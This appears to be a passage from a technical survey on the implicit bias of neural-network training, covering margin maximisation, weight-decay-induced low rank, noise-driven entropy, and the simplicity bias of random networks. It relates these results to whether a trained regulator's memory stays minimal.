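Networks that choose between options usually train on the logistic loss or its generalisation, cross-entropy. For two options, let f(x) be the network's output and b the correct label, 1 or −1. The margin, b·f(x), is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), approaches but never reaches zero as the margin grows. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its parameters can therefore always lower the loss, and their norm grows without limit.

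Soudry and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the direction of the parameters nevertheless converges if some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly. The limit is the direction of the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, which defines the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. This happens because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−margin), so the examples closest to the boundary dominate as the margins grow. The theorem allows any starting point but needs a sufficiently small learning rate and a loss with an exponential tail. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to other losses that fall faster than any polynomial and showed that it fails for heavier tails.

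The direction converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance to the limiting direction falls only like 1/log t. After a million steps, that distance is still about half what it was after a thousand.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for homogeneous deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalised margin is the smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ stands for all the parameters. They proved that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. In one experiment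 on handwritten digits, they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, and the normalised margin reached about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate.

The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case. Lyu and Li proved that the direction of θ approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimising ‖θ‖² while keeping every margin at 1 or more. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be a global minimum, and they note that counterexamples are easy to construct.

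Even so, the first-order conditions have a consequence for memory. At a KKT point,

θ = Σ αₙ bₙ ∇f(xₙ; θ), with every αₙ ≥ 0,

summed over the training examples. A parameter that affects none of the outputs has zero gradient on every example, so the equation sets it to zero. Suppose that a network writes an irrelevant coin toss C into memory and that nothing reads it. In the limiting direction, the weight that writes C is zero.

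But this result is about proportions. The weight that writes C keeps its initial value while the norm of the whole network grows like (log t)^(1/L). For a network of order 2, going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the norm by about 1.4. The weight therefore shrinks by less than a third relative to the norm, and anyone who reads the memory can still recover the coin toss.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the margin results to nearly homogeneous networks, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The extended results apply only after training brings the loss below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

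A simple recurrent network, which is the natural regulator for the two-stage theorem, cannot meet this condition. Suppose it stores h = ReLU(UX) after the early input X, computes ReLU(Wh + UY) when the late input Y arrives, and multiplies the result by v to get its answer. X passes through three sets of weights and Y through two, so multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the contribution of X by c³ and that of Y by c². As c goes to infinity, the answer comes to depend on X alone. The theorem guarantees that the margins stay positive in this limit, but they can't if Y determines which question the network has to answer. Networks that pass both inputs through the same number of layers avoid the problem.

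The norm also depends on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies two optimisers that developers use to train large language models. Muon maximises the margin relative to the largest singular value, or stretch factor, of any weight matrix. Adam, without its small stabilising constant, maximises the margin relative to the largest absolute value of any parameter. Both results assume that the learning rate decays and that the direction of the parameter vector converges.

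For irrelevant memory, the result for Adam is much weaker than for gradient descent. If only the largest parameter counts, every other parameter can take any value up to that size without penalty. The first-order conditions then no longer force the weight that writes C to zero, even as a proportion.

### When rank falls and norms grow

Another group of theorems concerns rank. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along different perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, so the output of a rank-3 matrix depends on only three numbers computed from the input, however long the input is. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and minimising it often produces matrices of low rank.

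The standard test case is matrix completion, in which an algorithm sees some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. One method is to write the matrix as a product W₂W₁ and train both factors by gradient descent to match the known entries. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that this tends to give a matrix with a low nuclear norm, even if the factors are large enough to represent any matrix. They conjectured that gradient descent reaches exactly the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps are small enough and it starts close enough to zero. Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, doubted this and suspected that no norm would describe what gradient descent prefers. In their experiments, matrix factorisation outperformed nuclear-norm minimisation,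 which suggested a stronger preference for low rank.

Razin and Cohen (2020) proved them right in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, using a 2×2 matrix. The known entries are 1 in the top right, 1 in the bottom left and 0 in the bottom right. The top left entry, x, is free. Every solution has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1, so the two singular values multiply to 1. At x = 0 both are 1, and the nuclear norm has its smallest value, 2. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1. The nuclear norm rises to 10.2, but the matrix is much closer to rank 1. Its effective rank, a continuous measure based on how evenly the singular values are spread, falls from 2 to about 1.06.

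Razin and Cohen show that the determinant keeps its sign under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training starts from a product with a positive determinant, the product can therefore approach the solutions but never equal one, because they all have determinant −1. As the two off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0, the determinant stays positive only if x grows without limit. Fitting the data therefore drives every norm of the matrix to infinity while the effective rank falls towards 1. For many common random starts, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however close to zero the start is.

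The counterexample still works if the bottom right entry is a small number ε instead of 0. The norms then stay finite, but they can exceed the minimum by any chosen factor if ε is small enough. The proof assumes that the layers start in balance with one another. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for a special start with two layers, and showed it by experiment in other cases.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give a different account of two-layer factorisation, in which gradient flow from an infinitely small start is equivalent, under some assumptions, to a greedy search for a low-rank solution. This account also yields counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise distinguishes norms from rank, stating that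 norms may be insufficient to explain implicit bias but that the evidence against them does not rule out rank minimisation.

Rank limits how many separate numbers a memory receives, so it is more closely related than the norm to what the memory holds. But it does not limit how many bits those numbers carry. For example, a matrix whose single row is 1, 2, 4, ..., 2¹⁹ has rank 1, but multiplying it by a vector of 20 fair bits gives one number from which all 20 bits can be recovered. Low rank implies little information only if each number has limited precision.

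### How weight decay lowers rank

Weight decay has a stronger effect on a signal that passes through two weights in succession than on one that passes through a single weight. Let the two weights be u and v, so that the overall strength is w = uv. For a given w, the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) is smallest when u and v are equal in size, and it then equals λ|w|. With a single weight w, the penalty is (λ/2)w², and its pull toward zero weakens as w shrinks. The pull from λ|w| stays constant as w shrinks, so it can bring w to exactly zero.

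Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved the corresponding result for products of matrices, such as those in the attention layers of language models. For matrices A and B, half the sum of their squared norms is at least the nuclear norm of ABᵀ, and the two are equal at every stationary point of training with weight decay. A local minimum with weight decay on A and B is therefore also a local minimum with a nuclear-norm penalty on ABᵀ, subject to the rank limit set by the shapes of A and B. Under gradient flow, the gap between the two objectives shrinks exponentially if A and B stay bounded, so weight decay favours low rank long before training ends.

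The effect of weight decay can be worked out exactly for a two-layer linear network with standardised inputs. Weight decay of strength λ subtracts λ from each singular value the network would learn without it, and sets those smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.5, the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. If a single matrix replaces the two layers, weight decay instead divides every value by 1 + λ, which gives 0.67, 0.53, 0.4, 0.27 and 0.13, so none becomes zero.

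A memory has the structure of the two-layer case, since some weights write to it and others read from it. Weight decay can therefore push a memory towards the minimal size that the minimality condition requires, but it can also push it below that size, because the threshold applies to relevant signals too. If a weak signal would improve the network's answers only slightly, weight decay removes it, even though optimal action requires it. Kobayashi and colleagues found signs of the low-rank effect in the published weights of LLaMA 2, a large language model, and report that low rank in attention layers can harm language modelling.

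The effect is stronger with more layers. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) cites a theorem for linear networks under which weight decay on L successive matrices amounts to penalising the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of their product. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds a hundredth as much to the penalty as a value of 1. With ten layers it adds 40 per cent as much, so the penalty is close to a count of the nonzero singular values.

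Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, reach low rank by a route that needs no assumption about the data. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example has rank at most 1, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Weight decay multiplies old contributions by slightly less than 1 at every step. After many steps, each weight matrix is almost entirely a sum of recent batch gradients, and its rank is at most about B times the number of steps that still count. To an accuracy of ε relative to the matrix's own size, the bound is

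B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ),

where η is the learning rate. The main assumption is that the norm of the matrix settles down.

The bound does not grow with the size of the network, but it can be very loose. Galanti and colleagues compare it with measured ranks in a network 10,000 units wide, with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.01 the bound is about 19,900, but a matrix of that width cannot have a rank above 10,000 anyway. Their experiments on image classifiers support the predicted direction of the effect better than its predicted size. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank, and the effect was absent without weight decay. Low rank made only a marginal difference to accuracy on new data.

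Sharper bounds require stronger assumptions. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves that if the gradient vanishes on every possible batch, the weight matrix of a certain two-layer network ends with rank at most two. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may be unrealistic and proves a weaker version, in which the matrix ends close to one of rank at most two.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) says that weight decay is now used in large-scale training mainly to keep optimisation stable. Developers do not set it with memory in mind. In the paper's experiments with models of up to 4 billion parameters, the value that gave the lowest loss was between 0.5 and 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the usual 0.1 for a model trained on 140. Higher values sometimes raised the loss but improved what the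 model could learn afterwards.

### Noise and the number of equivalent settings

The theorems so far describe training as a path that ends in one solution. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) instead ask how often noisy training would visit each function if it ran forever. They model training as Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow plus random noise of equal strength in all directions. A temperature T sets the amount of noise.

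Their simplest network is f(x) = uvx, which depends on its two parameters only through w = uv. Multiplying u by any number and dividing v by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The settings that compute a given function form a curve that runs off to infinity, and noise makes the parameters drift along it for ever. To obtain a stable distribution, Portilheiro and colleagues add the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²). The probability of a setting is then proportional to

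exp(−[loss + (λ/2)(u² + v²)]/T),

and the probability of a function is the total over all settings that compute it. The last step is to let λ approach zero. The outcome depends on whether the noise vanishes first.

If T goes to zero first, the distribution concentrates on the functions with the lowest loss and, among these, on those that can be computed with the smallest penalty. This smallest penalty is proportional to |w| for f(x) = uvx, where w = uv, and to the nuclear norm of the product for a product of two matrices. This limit recovers the norm penalties of the earlier literature.

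If T stays positive, the number of settings matters as well as the one with the smallest norm. As λ falls, the total over each curve grows without limit. Dividing by the common rate of growth leaves a finite factor for each function, and the logarithm of that factor is an entropy term that acts alongside the loss. For f(x) = uvx the factor is the same for every w, so the norm penalty that favors small w at zero temperature disappears in this limit at any positive temperature.

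For products of square matrices, the entropy term does vary. It favours matrices that shrink volumes in a typical subspace of about half the full dimension, which means matrices whose smaller singular values are close to zero. Portilheiro and colleagues simulated products of 4 × 4 matrices with the identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1, as the target. Over 2,048 runs without a penalty, the smaller singular values skewed towards zero, as the theory predicts.

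ReLU networks show an extreme form of the same bias. A ReLU unit whose input is always negative outputs 0 whatever its weights are, so a large region of parameter space computes the zero function. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the probability of the zero function approaches 1 as λ approaches zero, even if that function fits the data badly. They call this "heat death". In their simulations of a network with three hidden layers and no penalty, one unit after another began to output only 0, and the loss rose.

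A regulator in this state takes the same action whatever it observes, and nothing in its memory affects its actions. It is simpler than the two-stage theorem requires, and it fails the theorem's first condition, optimality. A preference for simplicity supports the good regulator argument only if the loss is strong enough to stop the simplification once the regulator's memory holds just the posterior.

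It is uncertain how far this applies to real training. Portilheiro and colleagues proved that unpenalised noisy training approaches their limit only for networks built from products of single weights, and the approach is very slow. Langevin noise also differs from the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which is stronger in some directions than in others. Other researchers have found that the noise of stochastic gradient descent pulls parameters towards balanced settings such as u = v, but the positive-temperature limit depends on the parameters moving far from balance.

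### From norm to bits

Norm and information are linked if the memory is noisy. Suppose that a memory stores M = wX + N, where X is a normally distributed observation and N is independent Gaussian noise. A standard formula gives

I(X;M) = ½ log₂(1 + w² var(X)/var(N)).

This is an upper limit for any other X with the same variance. Let var(X) = 1 and var(N) = 0.01, and suppose that nothing reads this part of the memory, so that only weight decay acts on w. At 0.003 per cent per step, the typical rate for large language models given earlier, the information falls as follows.

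| Weight w | Steps of decay from w = 1 | Information about X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.33 bits |
| 0.5 | 23,000 | 2.35 bits |
| 0.1 | 77,000 | 0.50 bits |
| 0.01 | 154,000 | 0.007 bits |

At first, each halving of the weight removes about one bit of information. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, the information falls in proportion to the square of the weight and soon becomes negligible. Without noise or rounding, shrinking w to 0.01 erases nothing. The amount of noise matters as much as the weight. If var(N) is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, a weight of 0.01 again carries 3.33 bits.

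Ordinary networks usually run without added noise, so rounding has to take its place in removing weak signals. Computers store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so a small number alone in a memory unit keeps its full relative precision. Rounding removes a weak signal only when the same unit also holds something larger. In a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, the representable numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so a signal of size 0.001 added to a value in that range is usually lost.

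With several memory units, the total norm does not fix the information. Let the observations be independent with variance 1, and let each unit have its own noise of variance 0.01. If one unit stores one observation with weight 1, the memory holds 3.33 bits. If 100 units store 100 different observations with weight 0.1 each, the sum of the squared weights is still 1, but the memory holds 50 bits. The norm does set a ceiling. Because ln(1 + z) is never more than z, the information is at most

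‖W‖² / (2 ln 2 · var(N)),

where W contains all the weights that write to memory. Here that comes to 72 bits.

The good regulator argument lacked a bound like this one, which limits the number of bits by a quantity that weight decay keeps small. Applied only to the weights that carry irrelevant observations, the bound limits the excess information in this linear example. It also explains why noise and weight decay together could separate relevant from irrelevant information. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, but the loss counteracts this shrinkage only for weights that carry something the network uses.

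### Which simplicity conditions the theorems support

Deterministic networks already meet the ban on needless randomness, so the theorems matter only for the other two conditions.

The proofs partly support the ban on needless variation. Fitting the data removes such variation on the training inputs if the training targets contain none. On new inputs, the solution with the smallest norm can still respond to something irrelevant, as the coin-toss example shows. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee for new inputs. It proves that, for a broad class of smooth networks with squared error, gradient descent with weight decay brings the training loss close to its lowest possible value. It then divides the input space into cells around the training inputs and bounds how much the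 learned function varies within a cell. But two observations with the same posterior can lie far apart, in different cells, and the bound does not compare the network's responses to them.

The theorems support a narrower claim about minimal memory than the two-stage theorem needs. If a network stores information that no later computation uses, weight decay shrinks the weights responsible for storing it, and noise or rounding can then erase the information.

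Weight decay may not remove excess information that the network does read. In the earlier design that stores 1,000 bits before computing their parity, the loss maintains the weights that carry those bits. Weight decay favours computing the parity first, but the theorems for deep networks guarantee only a KKT point or a local minimum, so the network may keep storing all 1,000 bits indefinitely.

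## Sampling random networks to see which functions they favour

The proofs about gradient descent and weight decay mostly don't show how a trained network responds to inputs outside its training data. Researchers also study this by experiment, at first without any training. They repeatedly draw a network's parameters at random and record which function the network computes, to see which functions come up often. If most parameter settings compute simple functions, training could end at a simple function merely because those settings fill most of the space it searches.

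### The parameter-function map

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings give the same function, so some functions can be far more likely than others when the parameters are random. P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of input values, so a 128-bit string listing the output for each one specifies the network's function. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. The samples ranged from 10 million to 10 billion parameter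 settings, drawn from Gaussian or uniform distributions of several widths.

If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same one twice. In the experiment, some functions recurred many times, and the frequencies covered the whole range that a sample of this size could detect. The choice of sampling distribution made little difference. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The fitted law gives the most common function about 1.1 per cent of all draws. Extrapolated to all 2¹²⁸ functions, it implies that their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though 10 billion draws can reveal only about the first ten of these.

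No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The method cuts the 128-bit string into "words", each a sequence that hasn't appeared earlier in the string, so a repetitive string yields few words. The estimated complexity is log₂ 128, or 7, times the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards. A string that averages 12 words scores 84, and the two constant strings score 7 by definition.

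Every function that appeared frequently had low complexity. The pattern also held for other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. A convolutional network applied to 1,000 photographs gave a similar result, although the probabilities were approximate and complexity was measured by the share of images close to a boundary between two classes.

### A one-sided bound

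Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The bound applies to many maps besides neural networks, including the one from RNA sequences to the shapes into which they fold.

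The bound follows from the fact that a suitable code can describe an output of probability P in about −log₂ P bits. Anyone who has a description of the map can work out all the probabilities and hence the code. A function that turns up once in 1,000 random draws therefore has a description of about 10 bits plus the description of the map. In symbols, K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) plus a constant, which rearranges to the bound with a = 1. The constant a allows for using an estimate in place of the true complexity.

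The argument is informative only if the map is much simpler than the functions it produces. This is plausible for large networks, because a short program can fill an architecture with parameters and evaluate it on every input, whereas a typical function of n binary inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. With seven inputs that is only 128 bits, probably less than the program needs, so at this size the evidence for the bias comes from the experiment rather than the theorem. The argument also does not prove that a given map is biased, because a map that made all functions equally likely would satisfy the bound too.

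The bound limits only how frequent a complex function can be, so a simple function may still be rare. On a universal computer that runs random programs, simple outputs are also fairly frequent, because each has a short program and random typing produces a short program fairly often. This need not be true of a neural network. A perceptron, which has no hidden layer, cannot compute the parity of its inputs with any weights, so parity has probability zero despite its very short program.

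In practice, many simple outputs have probabilities far below the bound, as *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that such outputs arise only from simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have little probability in total. A typical random draw therefore gives a function near the bound, but the particular simple function that a task requires may still be very rare.

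### Trained networks compared with random ones

To connect P(f) with learning, let S be a set of training examples and discard every random network that gets any of them wrong. Each function that fits S then has probability

P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S. Whatever bias P(f) has therefore carries over to the functions that remain.

A theorem links P(S) to success on new data. Suppose there are m examples and some function that the network can compute is right for all inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the average error ε of the random networks that fit them satisfies

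−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1).

With 1,000 examples, P(S) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 7.7 per cent. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a related result for a single random network that fits. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains the intuition. Someone who guesses until a network fits needs about 1/P(S) guesses, and so in effect chooses from only 1/P(S) candidates. For random sampling, this provides the kind of link between a bias and success on new data that Sterkenburg and colleagues demand, but only for data that random networks fit unusually often.

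Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the theorem to trained networks by assuming that stochastic gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images, the bound on the error was 13.4 per cent for handwritten digits and 48.5 per cent for photographs. The measured errors were 2.3 per cent and 32.0 per cent.

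In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even numbers from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts, stopping each run at the first pass with no training errors, and recorded how the network labelled 100 test images. A "function" here is one such set of 100 labels, and about 10³⁰ are possible. For comparison, they estimated P(f|S) with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

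The two sets of probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability of a fitting function is only about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for trained networks and 1.61 per cent for randomly sampled ones. Agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for Adam and other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for an LSTM (a recurrent network with gated memory) on film reviews.

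This agreement is easier to achieve than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a set of labels is roughly a product of 100 separate error rates. Any two methods with similar error rates on each image will therefore agree on all the common functions. The test also could not cover functions with many errors, because training almost never produces them.

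Valle Pérez and colleagues had already seen signs of a discrepancy. After training, the spread of the weights was about a tenth of what their random sampling assumed. When they sampled with the smaller spread, their error bounds rose above 50 per cent, no better than guessing. They suggested that gradient descent may have a useful bias beyond that of the map.

### How strong the bias has to be

If simplicity bias explains why networks succeed on new data, weakening the bias should make them do worse on it. ReLU networks cannot be used for this test, because their bias barely changes with the size of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh units in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, because larger weights make the functions of tanh networks more erratic. Their network again had seven binary inputs, but now had ten layers of 40 units, and they varied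 the standard deviation of the random weights, σ, from 1 to 8.

With σ = 8, the network still strongly favoured individual simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions can dominate because there are so many more of them. With σ = 1, P(f) fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels that growth and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely. With σ = 8, P(f) fell too slowly to cancel the growth, so random draws nearly always gave complex functions.

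A small change in the rate breaks the balance. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so a draw is 512 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 10.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of stochastic gradient descent from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the σ = 8 network made many more errors than the σ = 1 network and typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions well by combining P(f) with the chance that functions of each complexity fit the training data. Test error also rose with σ and with depth on handwritten digits and photographs.

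This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since Mingard and colleagues changed the bias and observed the effect on learning. But σ sets both the distribution for random sampling and the starting point for training, so the experiment does not isolate what gradient descent contributes. Mingard and colleagues also accept that training can add useful biases, especially by learning features of the data, and they think much of the recent progress in large models probably depends on these biases.

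### Dependence on architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which components produce the simplicity bias. They drew random weights for many architectures, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured how quickly the output varied across the grid and how well a compression algorithm could shorten that output. The measures agreed closely.

Random ReLU networks almost always computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the complexity of the functions rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Residual connections lowered complexity for every type of unit, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as gates and attention layers do, raised complexity. Width did not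 affect it. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data.

The multiplications matter for regulators because many networks that carry information from early inputs to late ones rely on gates or attention. Teney and colleagues found that random transformers, which use attention, still produce low-complexity sequences, but the strength of this bias depends on their other components. So being a neural network does not give every trained regulator the same simplicity bias.

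"Simple" here also differs from "having a short program". Teney and colleagues class modular arithmetic as complex because its output jumps up and down as the input increases, although a very short program can compute it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, state that a broadly applicable measure of simplicity is still missing, and propose one. It fits polynomials to a network's output along straight lines between data points and gives higher scores to outputs that need higher degrees. Among image classifiers trained in 27 different ways, those with higher scores had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Networks with smaller parameter norms also tended to have larger gaps, so a small norm was not a sign of good generalization.

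### Guess and check

The comparison by Mingard and colleagues used an approximation for infinitely wide networks. A more direct method, called guess and check, draws the parameters of an ordinary network at random until one setting fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this method and several others that need no gradients in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They concluded that success on new data does not depend strongly on the optimiser. Their explanation, now known as the volume hypothesis, is that parameter settings that do well on new data occupy much more of the parameter space than settings that fit only the training data.

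Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed part of this result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised gradient descent. Both groups used small image classifiers. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. But such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every training image is classified correctly, and training almost stops. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not alter its classifications.

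Widening the network improved gradient descent but hardly affected guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. The trained networks also had larger margins, in line with the theorems on margin maximisation. Extra depth harmed both methods, which suggests that the architecture is the cause. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for matrix factorisation, guess and check gets worse as the matrices become wider but better as the number of factors (the depth) grows, so the effect of depth varies between problems.

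Guess and check is feasible only with very little data. A random function matches 16 two-way labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Pakman and colleagues avoided this limit by using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the possible weights, changing a few at a time, and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all combinations equally shows how many weight settings produce each one. The team restricted every weight to 1 or −1, and its longest runs took more than three weeks.

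Their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, had the following test accuracies on handwritten digits. "Full-batch" gradient descent uses all the training images at every step.

| Training images | Random sampling | Stochastic gradient descent | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Stochastic gradient descent's advantage fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7, and it generally fell for the other networks and for pictures of clothing too. Pakman and colleagues argue that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), which used much more data. As they describe that work, the largest volume of well-fitting parameters often matched or beat carefully tuned gradient descent on test data. *Correlation between entropy and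 generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had found that the largest-volume solutions had very high test accuracy for a small network that separated points on spirals.

The table supports this reconciliation only in part. Higher accuracies leave less room for a difference in percentage points. In terms of errors, random networks made 1.6 times as many as stochastic gradient descent with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. Compared with full-batch gradient descent, however, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. Gradient descent thus adds a bias of its own in these experiments, at least when data are scarce. It is unknown how much of this bias remains in large networks with ordinary weights and millions of examples.

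### The local learning coefficient

Random sampling measures the total volume of parameter settings that compute a function. For a large trained network, researchers can more easily study the volume near the one solution that training found. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes this local volume with the local learning coefficient, λ. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines λ using V(ε), the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Each halving of ε therefore multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), which means the parameters require about λ more bits of precision.

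For one parameter with loss w², the interval where the loss is below ε has length 2√ε, so λ = ½. With loss w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the length is 2ε^¼ and λ = ¼. If d parameters each contribute a separate squared term, λ = d/2. In neural networks, λ is often lower because many changes to the parameters don't change the function. The network f(x) = uvx has two parameters, but if fitting the data requires uv = 1, the loss rises only when the parameters move off the curve of solutions, and λ is again ½.

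*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates λ to description length through two-part codes, which first describe a model at limited precision and then use it to encode the data. With n data points, the length of the model's description grows as λ log n. For a million parameters and a million data points, this is about 10 million bits if λ is 500,000 and about 200,000 bits if λ is 10,000. A low λ thus means that a coarse description of the network's parameters is enough.

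That does not mean a short program can compute its function, for two reasons that follow from the definitions. First, λ is a rate, and it leaves out the fixed number of bits needed to locate the solution. The functions f(x) = 0.5x and f(x) = wx, where w has a thousand random digits, both have λ = ½, but an exact program for the second must contain all the digits. Second, λ leaves out the information built into the architecture. If a network contains a fixed table of a million random bits and its one trainable weight scales the table's output, λ is again ½, but no short program computes the function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes the global version of λ as the complexity of a class of models relative to the true distribution, not as a property of a function alone.

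### From functions to regulators

A regulator's responses to its observations form an input-output function, so these results bear on the ban on needless variation. Suppose six binary inputs give the state of the system, a seventh records an irrelevant coin toss, and the training data cover all 64 states but only with heads. Only one of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit these data responds to tails exactly as it does to heads, so picking one of them uniformly at random would almost never produce it.

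The one-sided bound doesn't guarantee that P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, but if it is, a typical alternative is far less likely than the function that ignores the coin, because it needs about 64 extra bits to specify its answers after tails. Some alternatives, such as "always answer 0 after tails", need only a few extra bits. A function that makes an exception for one state after tails needs about six extra bits to name that state, but there are 64 such functions, so together they are about as likely as one rule that needs only a few extra bits. Simplicity bias therefore makes needless variation much rarer but doesn't rule it out.

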